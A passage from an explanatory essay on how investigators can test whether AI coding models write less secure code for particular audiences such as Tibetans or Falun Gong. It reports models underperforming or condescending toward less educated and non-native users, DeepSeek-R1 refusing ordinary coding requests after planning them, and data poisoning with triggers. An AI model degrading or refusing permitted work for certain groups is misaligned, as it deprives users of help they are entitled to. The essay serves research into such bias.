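Prompts for two audiences may also differ in how clearly they describe the task. This is especially likely when someone writes the prompts separately, as with CrowdStrike's prompts for a Uyghur website and a football fan site, or when the prompts come from real users, who may differ in how well they write English or how much experience they have with software.

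*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 165 Python tasks, each written at four levels of clarity. The clearest version read like an expert's specification, and the least clear read like a beginner's request, with missing details and some contradictions. None of the prompts mentioned security. From the clearest version to the least clear, the share of programs with access control flaws rose from 13.6% to 49.8%, and the share with error handling flaws rose from 23.1% to 58.6%. Failures of protective measures such as encryption rose only from 31.9% to 38.0%, and injection flaws barely changed.

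Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning mattered much less. For the clearest prompts, the rate of access control flaws was 13.6%, 12.4% and 13.7% across three wordings. Wang and colleagues call the effect of rewording minimal, but it was larger for flaws in how programs manage resources such as files, where the three rates were 18.4%, 23.7% and 22.4%. Some of that 5.3-point spread is probably chance, but it is wider than the 4.4-point gap for Tibet.

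Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, made smaller changes. They took 150 coding prompts, deleted one phrase at a time, and had three open models write 40,230 programs in Python, Java and C. Python programs had the most flaws, and deleting a phrase raised their average flaw rate from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen 2.5, from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4, and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene-V2. Each original rate comes from only 150 programs, so even the 7-point rise for Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.08.

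Cicalese and colleagues report that removing question words such as "how" made flaws in Python 1.7 to 1.9 times as common as other deletions did. But their percentages correspond to only 27 programs per model, all from tasks that happened to contain such a word, and those tasks may have been riskier to begin with. The study's highest ratio, 2.3, may also reflect differences between tasks, because it compares deletions from the first sentence of Java prompts with deletions from later sentences, which only the longer prompts have.

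Unclear prompts can also produce programs that run but do the wrong thing. In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), the share of such programs from GPT-4, now an old model, rose from 24% to between 54% and 89% when the task description was unclear. Yet *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found 69 programming problems that several models solved more often with altered or weakened descriptions. An investigator therefore can't predict whether a change of wording will improve or worsen the result, and has to test it.

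One test is to describe each audience in several ways, such as "run by Uyghurs", "operated by a Uyghur company" and "for a business with Uyghur owners". If only one of these produces a gap, the wording is more likely the cause. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that findings can depend on the cue used. The placebos need the same set of wordings, since otherwise the real audience would have more chances to produce an extreme result.

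An investigator can also move the modifier from the system prompt, where CrowdStrike had it, to the user's message, before or after the task. If the gap appears in only one position, it may come from the way the phrase interrupts the instructions. This evidence is weaker, because a model that does respond to the audience might also respond more strongly when the modifier is in some positions than in others. Moving the placebo to the same positions helps to separate the two possibilities.

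### When the audience changes the task

Some modifiers, like the US government agency in Booz Allen's test, give the model information it should use. For example, a website for Uyghur readers may need to display text from right to left, because Uyghur is usually written in an Arabic script. That requirement makes the program more complicated, which leaves more room for mistakes even if the model treats every audience alike.

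An investigator can check for this by showing experienced programmers both prompts, without the answers, and asking whether a good program for one should differ from a good program for the other. If so, the investigator can state the requirement in every prompt, so that the site for beekeepers also has to support right-to-left text. Another option is to use narrow tasks, such as a single function with fixed inputs and outputs, where the customer's identity can hardly matter.

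### Eighteen descriptions of the same programmer

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used tasks of this narrow kind. They gave two models 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and told the models whom they were assisting. The 18 personas combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience: "junior", meaning one year as a developer, and "senior", meaning seven. A neutral prompt included no persona. Because the personas describe the person requesting the code, the study doesn't test whether the models' work varies with who benefits from it.

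The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public. The study included more than 35,000 programs, not counting unfinished answers.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with the neutral prompt | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Average change with a persona | −1.54 points | +4.52 points |
| Range across the 18 personas | −0.19 to −3.60 | +3.41 to +5.69 |
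| Average change for juniors | −2.20 | +4.27 |
| Average change for seniors | −1.13 | +4.84 |

The junior and senior figures are averages of the published results for each persona. For Gemini, those 18 results average −1.67 points, slightly further below zero than the −1.54 that Gupta and colleagues report.

Within each model, the change had the same sign for all 18 personas, which suggests that much of it came from adding a description of any kind. Scores fell for Gemini but rose for GPT-OSS, so somebody who tested only one of them might conclude that Google's model gives worse help to Brazilians, Indians and Spaniards, or that OpenAI's model favours them. Because the same phrase can have opposite effects on two models, the direction of a single gap is very weak evidence of motive. The study had no placebo persona, such as a developer who enjoys hiking, which would have tested directly whether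 any added description changes the score.

Both averages are weaker evidence than 18 results in the same direction would normally be, because Gupta and colleagues ran each prompt once and compared all 18 of a model's persona runs with the same neutral run. If that neutral run scored high by chance, every persona would look worse. For Gemini, each persona's run had a different outcome from the neutral run on roughly 100 to 125 problems, which implies a chance variation of about 0.7 points in any one run's score. The average drop is a little over two standard errors, so it is moderate evidence of a small effect. After correction for 18 comparisons, only one persona, an Indian non-binary junior, did significantly worse than the neutral prompt.

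GPT-OSS often ran out of its output allowance before it finished an answer, which apparently explains most of its gain. After retries, 275 answers were still missing with the neutral prompt, compared with about 203 with each persona. The published percentages fit a total of 1,055 problems, so the missing answers apparently counted as wrong. Among finished answers, about 49.6% were correct with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with a persona. The personas may have shortened the model's reasoning, or the neutral run may have had a technical fault.

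Comparing juniors with seniors avoids relying on the neutral run. Gemini's solve rate was about 1.1 points lower for juniors, a difference of roughly three standard errors. GPT-OSS's was about 0.6 points lower, but it also left about six more answers unfinished for the average junior persona, enough to account for the whole difference.

Gemini's code for juniors was also harder to maintain. On a standard maintainability index, where higher is better, it averaged 68.2, compared with about 72.5 for seniors and 75.6 for the neutral prompt. GPT-OSS showed no significant difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have written longer, more instructive code for beginners, which lowers the score. Doing so would be a reasonable response to relevant information, but it would not explain why more of the programs for juniors were wrong.

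Security flaws showed no systematic pattern by persona. A scanner found 40 issues, all of low severity, in about 20,000 Gemini programs. It found 916 in the 16,117 GPT-OSS programs, with 48 for the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 for each persona. These results are weak evidence against the gaps CrowdStrike reported, because programming puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages, where most security flaws occur.

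Both models' outputs reflected the personas. About 65% of Gemini's answers included a culturally specific greeting, such as "Namaste" or "Olá". GPT-OSS mentioned nationality in 70% of its reasoning traces, and its scores still rose. A reference to the audience in a reasoning trace is therefore poor evidence that the audience made the work worse.

### Faults in the serving system

A gap can also come from the computers that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a case in unusual detail. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts, where the answers were worse. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who reached the wrong server was likely to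 reach it again with follow-up requests.

This could easily look like discrimination. If an investigator sent all the neutral requests early in August and all the Tibetan ones during that worst hour, and the wrong servers raised the flaw rate by 20 points, the Tibetan code would appear about three points worse because of the timing alone. Using one account for each audience could be just as misleading, because sticky routing might keep one account on the wrong server throughout the test.

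Another of the bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and caused obvious syntax errors in code. An investigator who found such errors only in the code for Tibet might well suspect they were deliberate. Anthropic itself had trouble finding the bugs, partly because its routine evaluations did not pick up the decline users were reporting.

A second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three problems in its coding products in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction in the system prompt to be brief lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Customers who used the model directly through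 Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but two months later it announced the hidden limits on Fable 5, so testing is still necessary despite such assurances.

The remedy is to shuffle all the prompts together, so that requests for every audience are spread over the same hours and servers, and to start a new session for each prompt. Repeating a small set of neutral prompts throughout the experiment will show whether quality has drifted. The investigator should also record the exact model version and settings, and use the API instead of a consumer app, whose system prompt may change without notice.

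If the weights are public, the investigator can run a fixed copy, as CrowdStrike did with R1. The developer then can't change anything during the test, but the investigator's own serving software may still have faults. One of the bugs in the 2025 postmortem appeared only with certain batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the hardware processes together). Each batch should therefore contain a mixture of audiences, including the placebos.

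## Testing for biased training data

If a gap remains after the investigator has subtracted the placebos and shuffled the requests, the model may have learned it from its training text.

### How a text predictor matches quality

To predict text well, a base model has to use clues about what kind of document it is continuing. A file that opens with tidy comments and careful checks usually continues that way, and a file full of misspellings and shortcuts rarely improves. A model that continued both files with equally good code would predict less accurately than one that matched the quality of each, so training rewards matching. A place name can be a clue to the kind of document, just as a misspelling can.

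In symbols, with s standing for a style of code:

P(flaw | task, audience) = Σₛ P(flaw | task, s) × P(s | task, audience)

The left side is the probability that the code has a flaw. The right side multiplies each style's flaw rate by the probability that the model adopts that style for this audience, and adds up the results.

Suppose a model writes either careless code, which has flaws 60% of the time, or careful code, which has flaws 14.4% of the time. If it writes carelessly in 10% of its answers, the overall flaw rate is 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 14.4%, or 19%. If mentioning Tibet raises the careless share to 28%, the rate becomes 0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 14.4%, or 27.2%. These overall rates match the ones CrowdStrike published for DeepSeek-R1. In this example, the model writes careful code less often when Tibet is mentioned, but is no worse at writing it.

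In the example, the odds of careless code rise from 1:9 to 3.5:9. If the model has learned the true proportions, mentions of Tibet would have to be 3.5 times as common in careless training files as in careful ones. With the fairer baseline of 22.8%, the rate for industrial control systems with no named place, the factor is about 1.7. Both factors depend on the invented flaw rates for the two styles, and other pairs of rates fit just as well. If careless code always had a flaw and careful code had one 10% of the time, the careless share would have to rise only from 10% to 19%.

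A good fit therefore doesn't distinguish biased data from inferred badness. The same equation with the same numbers describes inferred badness if the two styles are honest work and work for a client the writer despises, which they could equally be. The explanations differ in whether the name changes the probabilities because poor code appeared near it in training (biased data) or because it has a bad reputation (inferred badness).

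Comparing audiences such as village schools and tobacco companies could help to show whether the cause is biased training data or the model's inference that an audience is bad. Village schools are well liked but probably have plenty of amateur code, while tobacco companies are widely disliked and can afford good programmers. The model should write worse code for the schools if the training data is the cause, and worse code for the tobacco companies if the inference is the cause.

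### Early evidence from code models

The best evidence for quality matching in code comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The researchers tested Codex, a text predictor that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. They gave it 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early.

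Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, so it was capable of better. The difference grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

The model might have done worse when given buggy examples only because they were unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code with similar bugs. The effect's growth with model size also fits quality matching, since a larger model should be better at recognising what kind of file it is completing.

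In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing the effect of a name. They had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete a Python function that removes an email address from a database. They changed small details elsewhere in the file and used static analysis to count the suggestions that allowed SQL injection.

| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
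|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov, lead author of a very popular Python library | 4 of 25 |
| Author given as Hammond Pearce, who led the study | 11 of 24 |
| Misspelled words in names and comments | 13 of 23 |
| Comment asks for the work "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 |

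Pearce and colleagues had expected Petrov's name to help because his code is so widely used that people have probably checked it for security errors. The difference between the results for the two names has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence in a study that tried 17 versions of the file. Neither name's results differ significantly from those for the unchanged file, and Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. But chance could hardly explain the difference between 0 of 18 and 17 of 18. The existing code in a file can clearly determine the quality of what follows, but this experiment doesn't establish that a name can.

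### Less educated users and non-native speakers

Codex only continued text. Assistants get further training that should make them helpful to everyone, and that training might remove the tendency to match the quality of the prompt.

Perez and colleagues (2022) put a short biography of the user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They reported that the model gave more wrong answers to "very uneducated" users than to "very educated" ones. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) summarises the experiment.

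Vaugrante and colleagues tried to reproduce this with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 750 reasoning problems. They found no significant difference, and the models scored 0.1 percentage points higher on average for the uneducated users. But they did not use TruthfulQA, and a model might repeat a popular myth to somebody who seems likely to believe it while still doing that person's arithmetic correctly.

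In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three models on TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They used biographies to vary the user's education, English proficiency and country. All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. In one experiment, they used a pair of biographies for an American and another pair for an Iranian. Within each pair, the level of education differed, but the wording and hobbies were nearly the same. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

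| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

The biographies made almost no difference to GPT-4's score. Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by only about four for the less educated American and one for the more educated Iranian. Llama's score fell by 21 points for the more educated American, more than for the less educated one, so the drop can't be a response to poor education. These biographies may just have distracted it. Llama's score didn't fall with a different set of biographies, based on the web pages of real doctoral students.

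Claude's lower scores partly reflect refusals, which count against accuracy. Across both sets of questions, it declined to answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the models' refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

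Some of Claude's replies look very much like text prediction. One opened with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English". Another correctly told Alexei, a fictional Russian villager, "Bar graph is right answer", but imitated the English in his biography. Claude also refused to tell one less educated user when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. That reply looks more like the result of training on refusals, since it doesn't imitate anyone's style.

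Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes: biases in the training data, and human raters who reward answers that confirm what they already believe. Their experiment can't separate the two, because all three models had been through both stages of training.

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) used 12,519 prompts written by 124 people with different native languages. On questions with an objectively correct answer, the gaps were small. GPT-4o, for example, scored 94% for native English speakers and 93% for others. When predicting the rating in a food review, it scored 84% for non-native speakers and 77% for native speakers. Overall, the models also did better at text generation for non-native speakers.

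The results changed when Reusens and colleagues told the models whether each user was a native speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet then scored 88% for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers on the objective questions. When they swapped the labels, it scored 63% for native speakers and 87% for non-native speakers, so almost all of the gap came from the label, not from how people wrote. Some of the lost points were not factual errors, though. When told it was addressing a non-native speaker, Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, which the automatic grading could easily have marked wrong.

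### Newer models

These are all old models now, but there are more recent results. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The tasks all involved writing, such as summaries, letters and fiction. An LLM judge rated the answers from 1 to 5.

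When a prompt was poorly organised or had weak vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness, but the models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes much. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

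We would expect this result if later training had removed the most obvious kind of matching and left some of the rest. But part of it has a simpler explanation, since one of the aspects was content, and a prompt with vague content gives the model less information. When Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, more fluent prompts still generally got better answers, but the effect of organisation was close to zero. None of the prompts varied a stated audience, so the study supports quality matching in general and not an effect of group names.

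The closest recent test for code is by Gupta and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved slightly fewer problems for junior developers than for senior ones. About a third of its answers also contained at least four words in the developer's native language, although the prompts were in English. Using those words matches the audience in a sense, but it affects the text around the program and doesn't necessarily make the program worse.

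*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) examined how models represent facts internally. These representations stayed stable when the user's stated identity changed, even though the answers varied noticeably. This suggests that the models still had the knowledge but used it differently, as quality matching would predict. A model that withheld knowledge for any other reason might show the same pattern.

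### Testing the base model

An investigator can test the data explanation most directly by running prompts with the same modifiers on the base model, before any instruction tuning. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which it made R1, so the test is possible for the best-known case. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo reported results for finished assistants.

A base model doesn't take instructions, so the prompt has to be the beginning of a document, such as a source file with the comment "Payment module for a bank based in Tibet" followed by the name of a function for the model to complete. CrowdStrike's wording, "You are a helpful assistant", would be a poor choice because, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), "I" and "you" reliably refer to the user and the model only after instruction tuning. The paper's prompts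 therefore omit these pronouns for both the base and the tuned model.

The prompt's format can determine the test's result. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often a cue in the prompt changed a correct answer from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the same 22 questions, the cue changed the answer 86% of the time in plain text, 45% of the time when the prompt included earlier questions and answers laid out as a chat, and never when those earlier questions and answers were in a single message. Someone who tested only the last format would have concluded that the base model ignored the cue. A finding of no gap between audiences is therefore convincing only if it holds in several formats.

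The tuned model also has to be tested in the base model's prompt format, or the comparison will mix up the effects of tuning and format. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) uses three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model in its normal chat format. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of tuning, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of format. The study also calculates the smallest difference each comparison could reliably detect, so that readers don't mistake a null result from a weak test for evidence of no effect.

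That study shows that a base model can respond strongly to descriptions of a group, although it was about simulated people, not code. On a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1 for no overlap, the base model's answers for different groups were 0.19 to 0.23 apart, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for real people.

If DeepSeek's base model had the same gap as R1, the cause would be in the pretraining text, but it would not have to be poor code. The text might also contain negative opinions of Tibet, tampered files or answers from other companies' assistants. If the base model had no gap in any format, and the test was large enough to find one, biased data could not be the whole explanation.

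The base model may also have a smaller gap than the tuned model, because training data could start a gap that tuning then widens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found a similar pattern in the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. The ten attention heads with the strongest effect in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Picking the heads that were strongest after tuning exaggerates the difference, but the effects were still about a third larger across all the early heads in the comparison. CrowdStrike's distilled model had a different base model but often had larger gaps than R1, which hints that R1's pretraining data was not the only cause.

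### Whether there is enough Tibetan code

Biased training data, the explanation experts gave the Washington Post, can account for the Tibet result only if the training text included poor code and something in that text marked it as written in Tibet or for Tibetans. If a programmer in Lhasa writes an ordinary payment library with English comments, nothing in the file connects it to Tibet. The programmer's GitHub profile may give a location, but the profile isn't part of the training data if the model is trained on the files alone.

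Some code mentions Tibet, but much of it probably has little to do with banks or control systems there. Address forms often contain a list of Chinese provinces, and since the list also includes Beijing, a model can't learn from it that Tibet is different. Other files deal with Tibetan fonts, dictionaries or religious texts, and their authors may live anywhere. For these files to cause the reported gap, their code would have to be unusually careless, and the model would have to carry the association between Tibet and careless code over from fonts to payment systems.

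The explanation is even harder to apply to the Islamic State, which had the highest flaw rate in the Post's story, because very few public programs can be labeled as written for it. The explanation also fits Taiwan poorly, but for the opposite reason. Taiwan has a large technology industry, and presumably a good deal of competent code mentions it.

DeepSeek has not published its training data, but an investigator can search an open collection such as The Stack, which consists of public code from GitHub. The search should cover comments, documentation, organisation names and displayed text. The search terms should include "Xizang", the Chinese government's preferred name for Tibet, and the Chinese characters for Tibet. Graders can then score the security of this code, and of code that does similar tasks but mentions other regions, with the place names hidden, so that the scores can be compared.

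This check doesn't need many files. If 10% of ordinary code and 28% of code mentioning Tibet were careless, as in the example above, about 70 unrelated projects on each side would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. With the fairer baseline of 18%, it would take about 300 on each side. If an investigator can't find even 70 suitable projects that mention Tibet, that is a reason to doubt that a model learned the pattern from them. It isn't conclusive, because a pattern planted deliberately might need fewer files than one that arose naturally. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that attackers can corrupt training data so that a model misbehaves in response to particular triggers.

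A search limited to code can also miss the source of an association. When Chen and colleagues at OpenAI prompted Codex to write comments about religious groups, words such as "terrorist" and "violent" appeared more often for Islam than for other religions. But when they searched the comments in Codex's GitHub data, they did not find that negative words were more common near the names of religious groups. Codex had started as a general language model, so it had presumably learned the association from ordinary web text. A model could similarly learn from news articles to link Tibet with something negative, without seeing a bad Tibetan program. That would count against the biased-data explanation as defined here.

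### Changing the clues in the prompt

When the training data is secret, testers can compare real places with invented ones. If "based in Velmora" makes the code as bad as "based in Tibet" does, poor Tibetan code in the training data isn't needed to explain the drop in quality. The drop may come from the rarity of the name or from a general tendency to treat unfamiliar places as small and poor. Testing several invented names is better than testing one, because a model may associate a name's sound with a region or treat the whole request as fiction.

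Real but little-known regions allow a more precise test. An investigator could pick 40 regions with no political controversy attached, measure the quality of the code that mentions each one in an open collection, and measure how often the model writes flawed code for each. If biased data is the cause, regions with worse code in the collection should get worse code from the model. The investigator could then add politically sensitive regions to see whether they follow the same pattern. If Tibet's flaw rate were far above what the quality of the code mentioning it predicted, the excess would need another explanation.

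Another approach is to override the clue by asking for expert work. In the two-style example, if such a request cut the odds of careless code to a fifth for every audience, the careless share would fall from 10% to about 2% without the mention of Tibet and from 28% to about 7% with it. The gap would shrink from 8.2 points to 2.3.

Asking a model for better work may do very little. Telling Codex to write correct code hardly helped, and Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable more often when the comment asked for security, although that difference could easily be chance. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the common advice to tell a model it is an expert improved results by an average of only one percentage point, which was not significant. Hirundo also reported a gap for its American defence contractor when the prompt asked for secure code. A gap that remains after such a request is therefore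 weak evidence against the data explanation. Nor is it strong evidence for that explanation if the gap disappears, because a request for security might also override reluctance that has another cause.

Showing the model careful code is a stronger intervention. An investigator can put the same secure function at the top of every prompt and vary only the audience. If the model is just matching the quality of the file, a place name should then have almost no effect, given how completely an existing function changed Copilot's suggestions. If the gap stayed as large as before, quality matching would be an unlikely cause. The tasks must stay difficult even with the example, since a model that made no mistakes couldn't show a gap.

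### Tracing and retraining

An investigator with access to both the weights and the training data can try to find the documents responsible for the worse work. The simplest method is to search the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word, but this will probably find little. Chen and colleagues report that Codex's output matched its training data in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and that the matches were common expressions that appear in many files.

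Influence functions look for documents that affected the output without supplying its exact words. They estimate how some quantity would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Here the quantity, g, could be the log-probability of a flawed program after "based in Tibet" minus its log-probability after "based in Tyrol". For a small increase in the weight of document d, the change in g per unit of added weight is approximately:

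−∇g(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

In this formula, θ is the model's weights and L(d, θ) is its prediction error on the document. ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means that counting the document more heavily in training would widen the gap. For a large model the calculation is only a rough approximation, so the investigator should confirm the result by retraining the model without the highest-scoring documents.

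This method can help separate explanations that fit the style equation equally well. If the highest-scoring training examples were careless programs that mention Tibet, that would support biased data. Hostile articles about Tibet would point towards inferred badness, and refusals would point towards instruction tuning. Nobody outside DeepSeek can run this test on R1, because its training data is not public. Outsiders can run it on a model such as OLMo, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. A quality gap in OLMo would show that publicly available text can cause one, but not that it did so in R1.

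Retraining on balanced data would be the most convincing test. The investigator trains one model on the original files and another on the same files with the place names randomly shuffled among them. Both training sets contain the same amount of good and bad code and the same number of mentions of Tibet, so only the association between code quality and place name differs. If the gap appears with the original names and disappears with the shuffled ones, the association caused it. Because training is partly random, the investigator needs to train several models of each kind.

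Chen and colleagues suggested another way to break the link, which is to label training files by code quality and then ask the trained model for "high quality" code. If the labels are accurate and the model relies on them, a place name no longer gives it useful information about how good the code should be. The gap should then close for every audience, if quality matching caused it.

The same kind of experiment can test whether the training data contained enough careless code for Tibet to cause the gap. An investigator could add careless programs for an invented place to the training data, first 10, then 100, then 1,000, and see how many it takes to produce a gap. If it takes thousands and an open collection contains only a few dozen comparable programs for Tibet, ordinary poor code is an unlikely cause. Cost will limit most such experiments to small models, which may understate the effect,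 since the difference in Codex's performance between good and bad prompts grew with model size.

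## Testing for a side effect of instruction tuning

If a base model writes equally secure code for every audience and the assistant made from it does not, the gap arose during instruction tuning. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because tuning a model on a limited set of examples can also change its behaviour on requests that the examples never covered.

### Three ways it could happen

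Refusal training could lower the quality of the help that a model does give. Developers show the model requests it should decline, and it has to generalise from these to new ones. When a new request is borderline, the model may start to help but stop early or leave something out, such as the login check in a program.

Training on ratings could lower quality if raters like answers that match the user's apparent level. Developers usually use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an answer, and then train the assistant to score well on it. If raters prefer short, simple code for users who seem to be beginners, the assistant may learn to leave out input checks for those users.

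A very small bias in the ratings could be enough. In a common form of this training, the ideal end result for two candidate programs, one secure and one flawed, is:

odds of the secure program after training = odds before training × exp(m / β)

Here m is the reward model's score for the secure program minus its score for the flawed one, and β controls how close the assistant must stay to its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1, a common choice, and m is 0.047 lower for one audience. The odds of flawed code for that audience then rise by a factor of 1.6, which matches the rise from 19% to 27.2% that CrowdStrike reported. On the usual scale for reward scores, a drop of 0.047 means raters choose the secure program 69% of the time instead of 70%. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the actual effect would probably be smaller.

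There is little direct evidence for this route. A developer could test it easily by giving the reward model the same two programs with different audiences in the prompt and checking whether m changes.

Political training could lower the quality of a model's work by attaching negative associations to a name, as CrowdStrike proposed for DeepSeek-R1. The model would then react as if it had inferred something bad from the name, but the association would be a side effect of tuning done for another purpose.

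### Refusals in DeepSeek-R1

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of CrowdStrike's tests, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before these refusals, R1's reasoning traces often contained plans for the work, with system requirements and pieces of code. Some traces included statements that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping "might be against policies", followed by a decision to focus on the technical work anyway. CrowdStrike called the last-moment refusal an "intrinsic kill switch" because it had to be built into the weights.

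In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 political prompts in English that R1 censored but none of three other models had flagged as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest, skipping its reasoning in both. By contrast, its refusals to write code came after a full plan, so they look less like memorised replies and more like a tendency to refuse that had spread to a task the political training may not have covered.

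The refusals do not show that R1's reluctance also affects the code it agrees to write. An investigator could check by grading the code in the traces of refused requests. If that code is as secure as the code R1 plans for other audiences, R1 was still planning competent work when it refused. The investigator could also send the same prompt many times and compare the runs in which R1 mentions a policy with those in which it doesn't. If the code is worse only in the runs that mention a policy, it is more likely that the reluctance affects the code, though something else could cause both the mention and the flaws.

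Censorship training might also worsen code by making the model reason less. Naseh and colleagues tuned a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other sensitive topics and more often answered ordinary science questions without reasoning. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models wrote more secure code on average than other models of the same size. A model that learned to skip its reasoning when a prompt contains a sensitive name might therefore write worse code without any hostility to the group. Comparing the length of R1's reasoning for Tibet and for the placebos would test this.

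The same experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the censored examples barely affected the model's general ability. It solved 81.2% of 500 maths problems after training with the 30 censored answers and 84.6% after training without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its score on difficult science questions rose slightly. But none of those problems was for a customer in Taiwan, so the experiment could not have detected a loss limited to that audience.

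An investigator who studies refusals also needs to separate political refusals from ordinary safety refusals. Naseh and colleagues found that an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, censored about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on topics sensitive in China, largely because the requests were harmful in themselves. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a prompt and checking whether the model refuses less often. For code, this would mean comparing prompts that say "run by the Falun Gong" with prompts that name another spiritual movement, one the Chinese government does not oppose.

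Another test is to compare languages. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They suggested that the political training may have emphasised some languages more than others. If that training also causes the gap in code quality, the gap should be smaller in Farsi than in Chinese. Each language would need its own placebos, because the model may write worse code in Farsi for everyone.

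### The distilled model

CrowdStrike often found larger gaps in the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B than in R1. DeepSeek built the distilled model on a Llama model that the US company Meta had pretrained, so the effect does not require DeepSeek's pretraining data. This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of the biased-data explanation, in which poor Tibetan code in DeepSeek's own collection caused the gap.

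The evidence does not rule out training data in general. Meta presumably trained Llama on much of the same public web text, which could contain the same associations. The new model could also have learned R1's habits from R1's answers. The obvious comparison is with the Llama model before DeepSeek trained it. If that model has no gap, the distillation introduced the gap. CrowdStrike may already have the answer, because it also tested a 70-billion-parameter model from a Western company, but it didn't name the model or publish the model's results for each audience.

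If R1's answers carried the effect, we might expect them to have carried R1's censorship too. Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled Llama model censored only 0.15% of the prompts that R1 had censored, or about 15 of them. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, often with the reasoning cut short. The distilled model therefore seems to have kept some of the political training, but much less than R1.

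The distilled model censors far less than R1, yet its code is reportedly at least as biased. This is some evidence against the idea that the censorship and the insecure code have the same source. Distillation might have passed on the negative associations without the stock answers that usually accompany them. Or the larger gap might come from ordinary distraction, which placebo modifiers would reveal.

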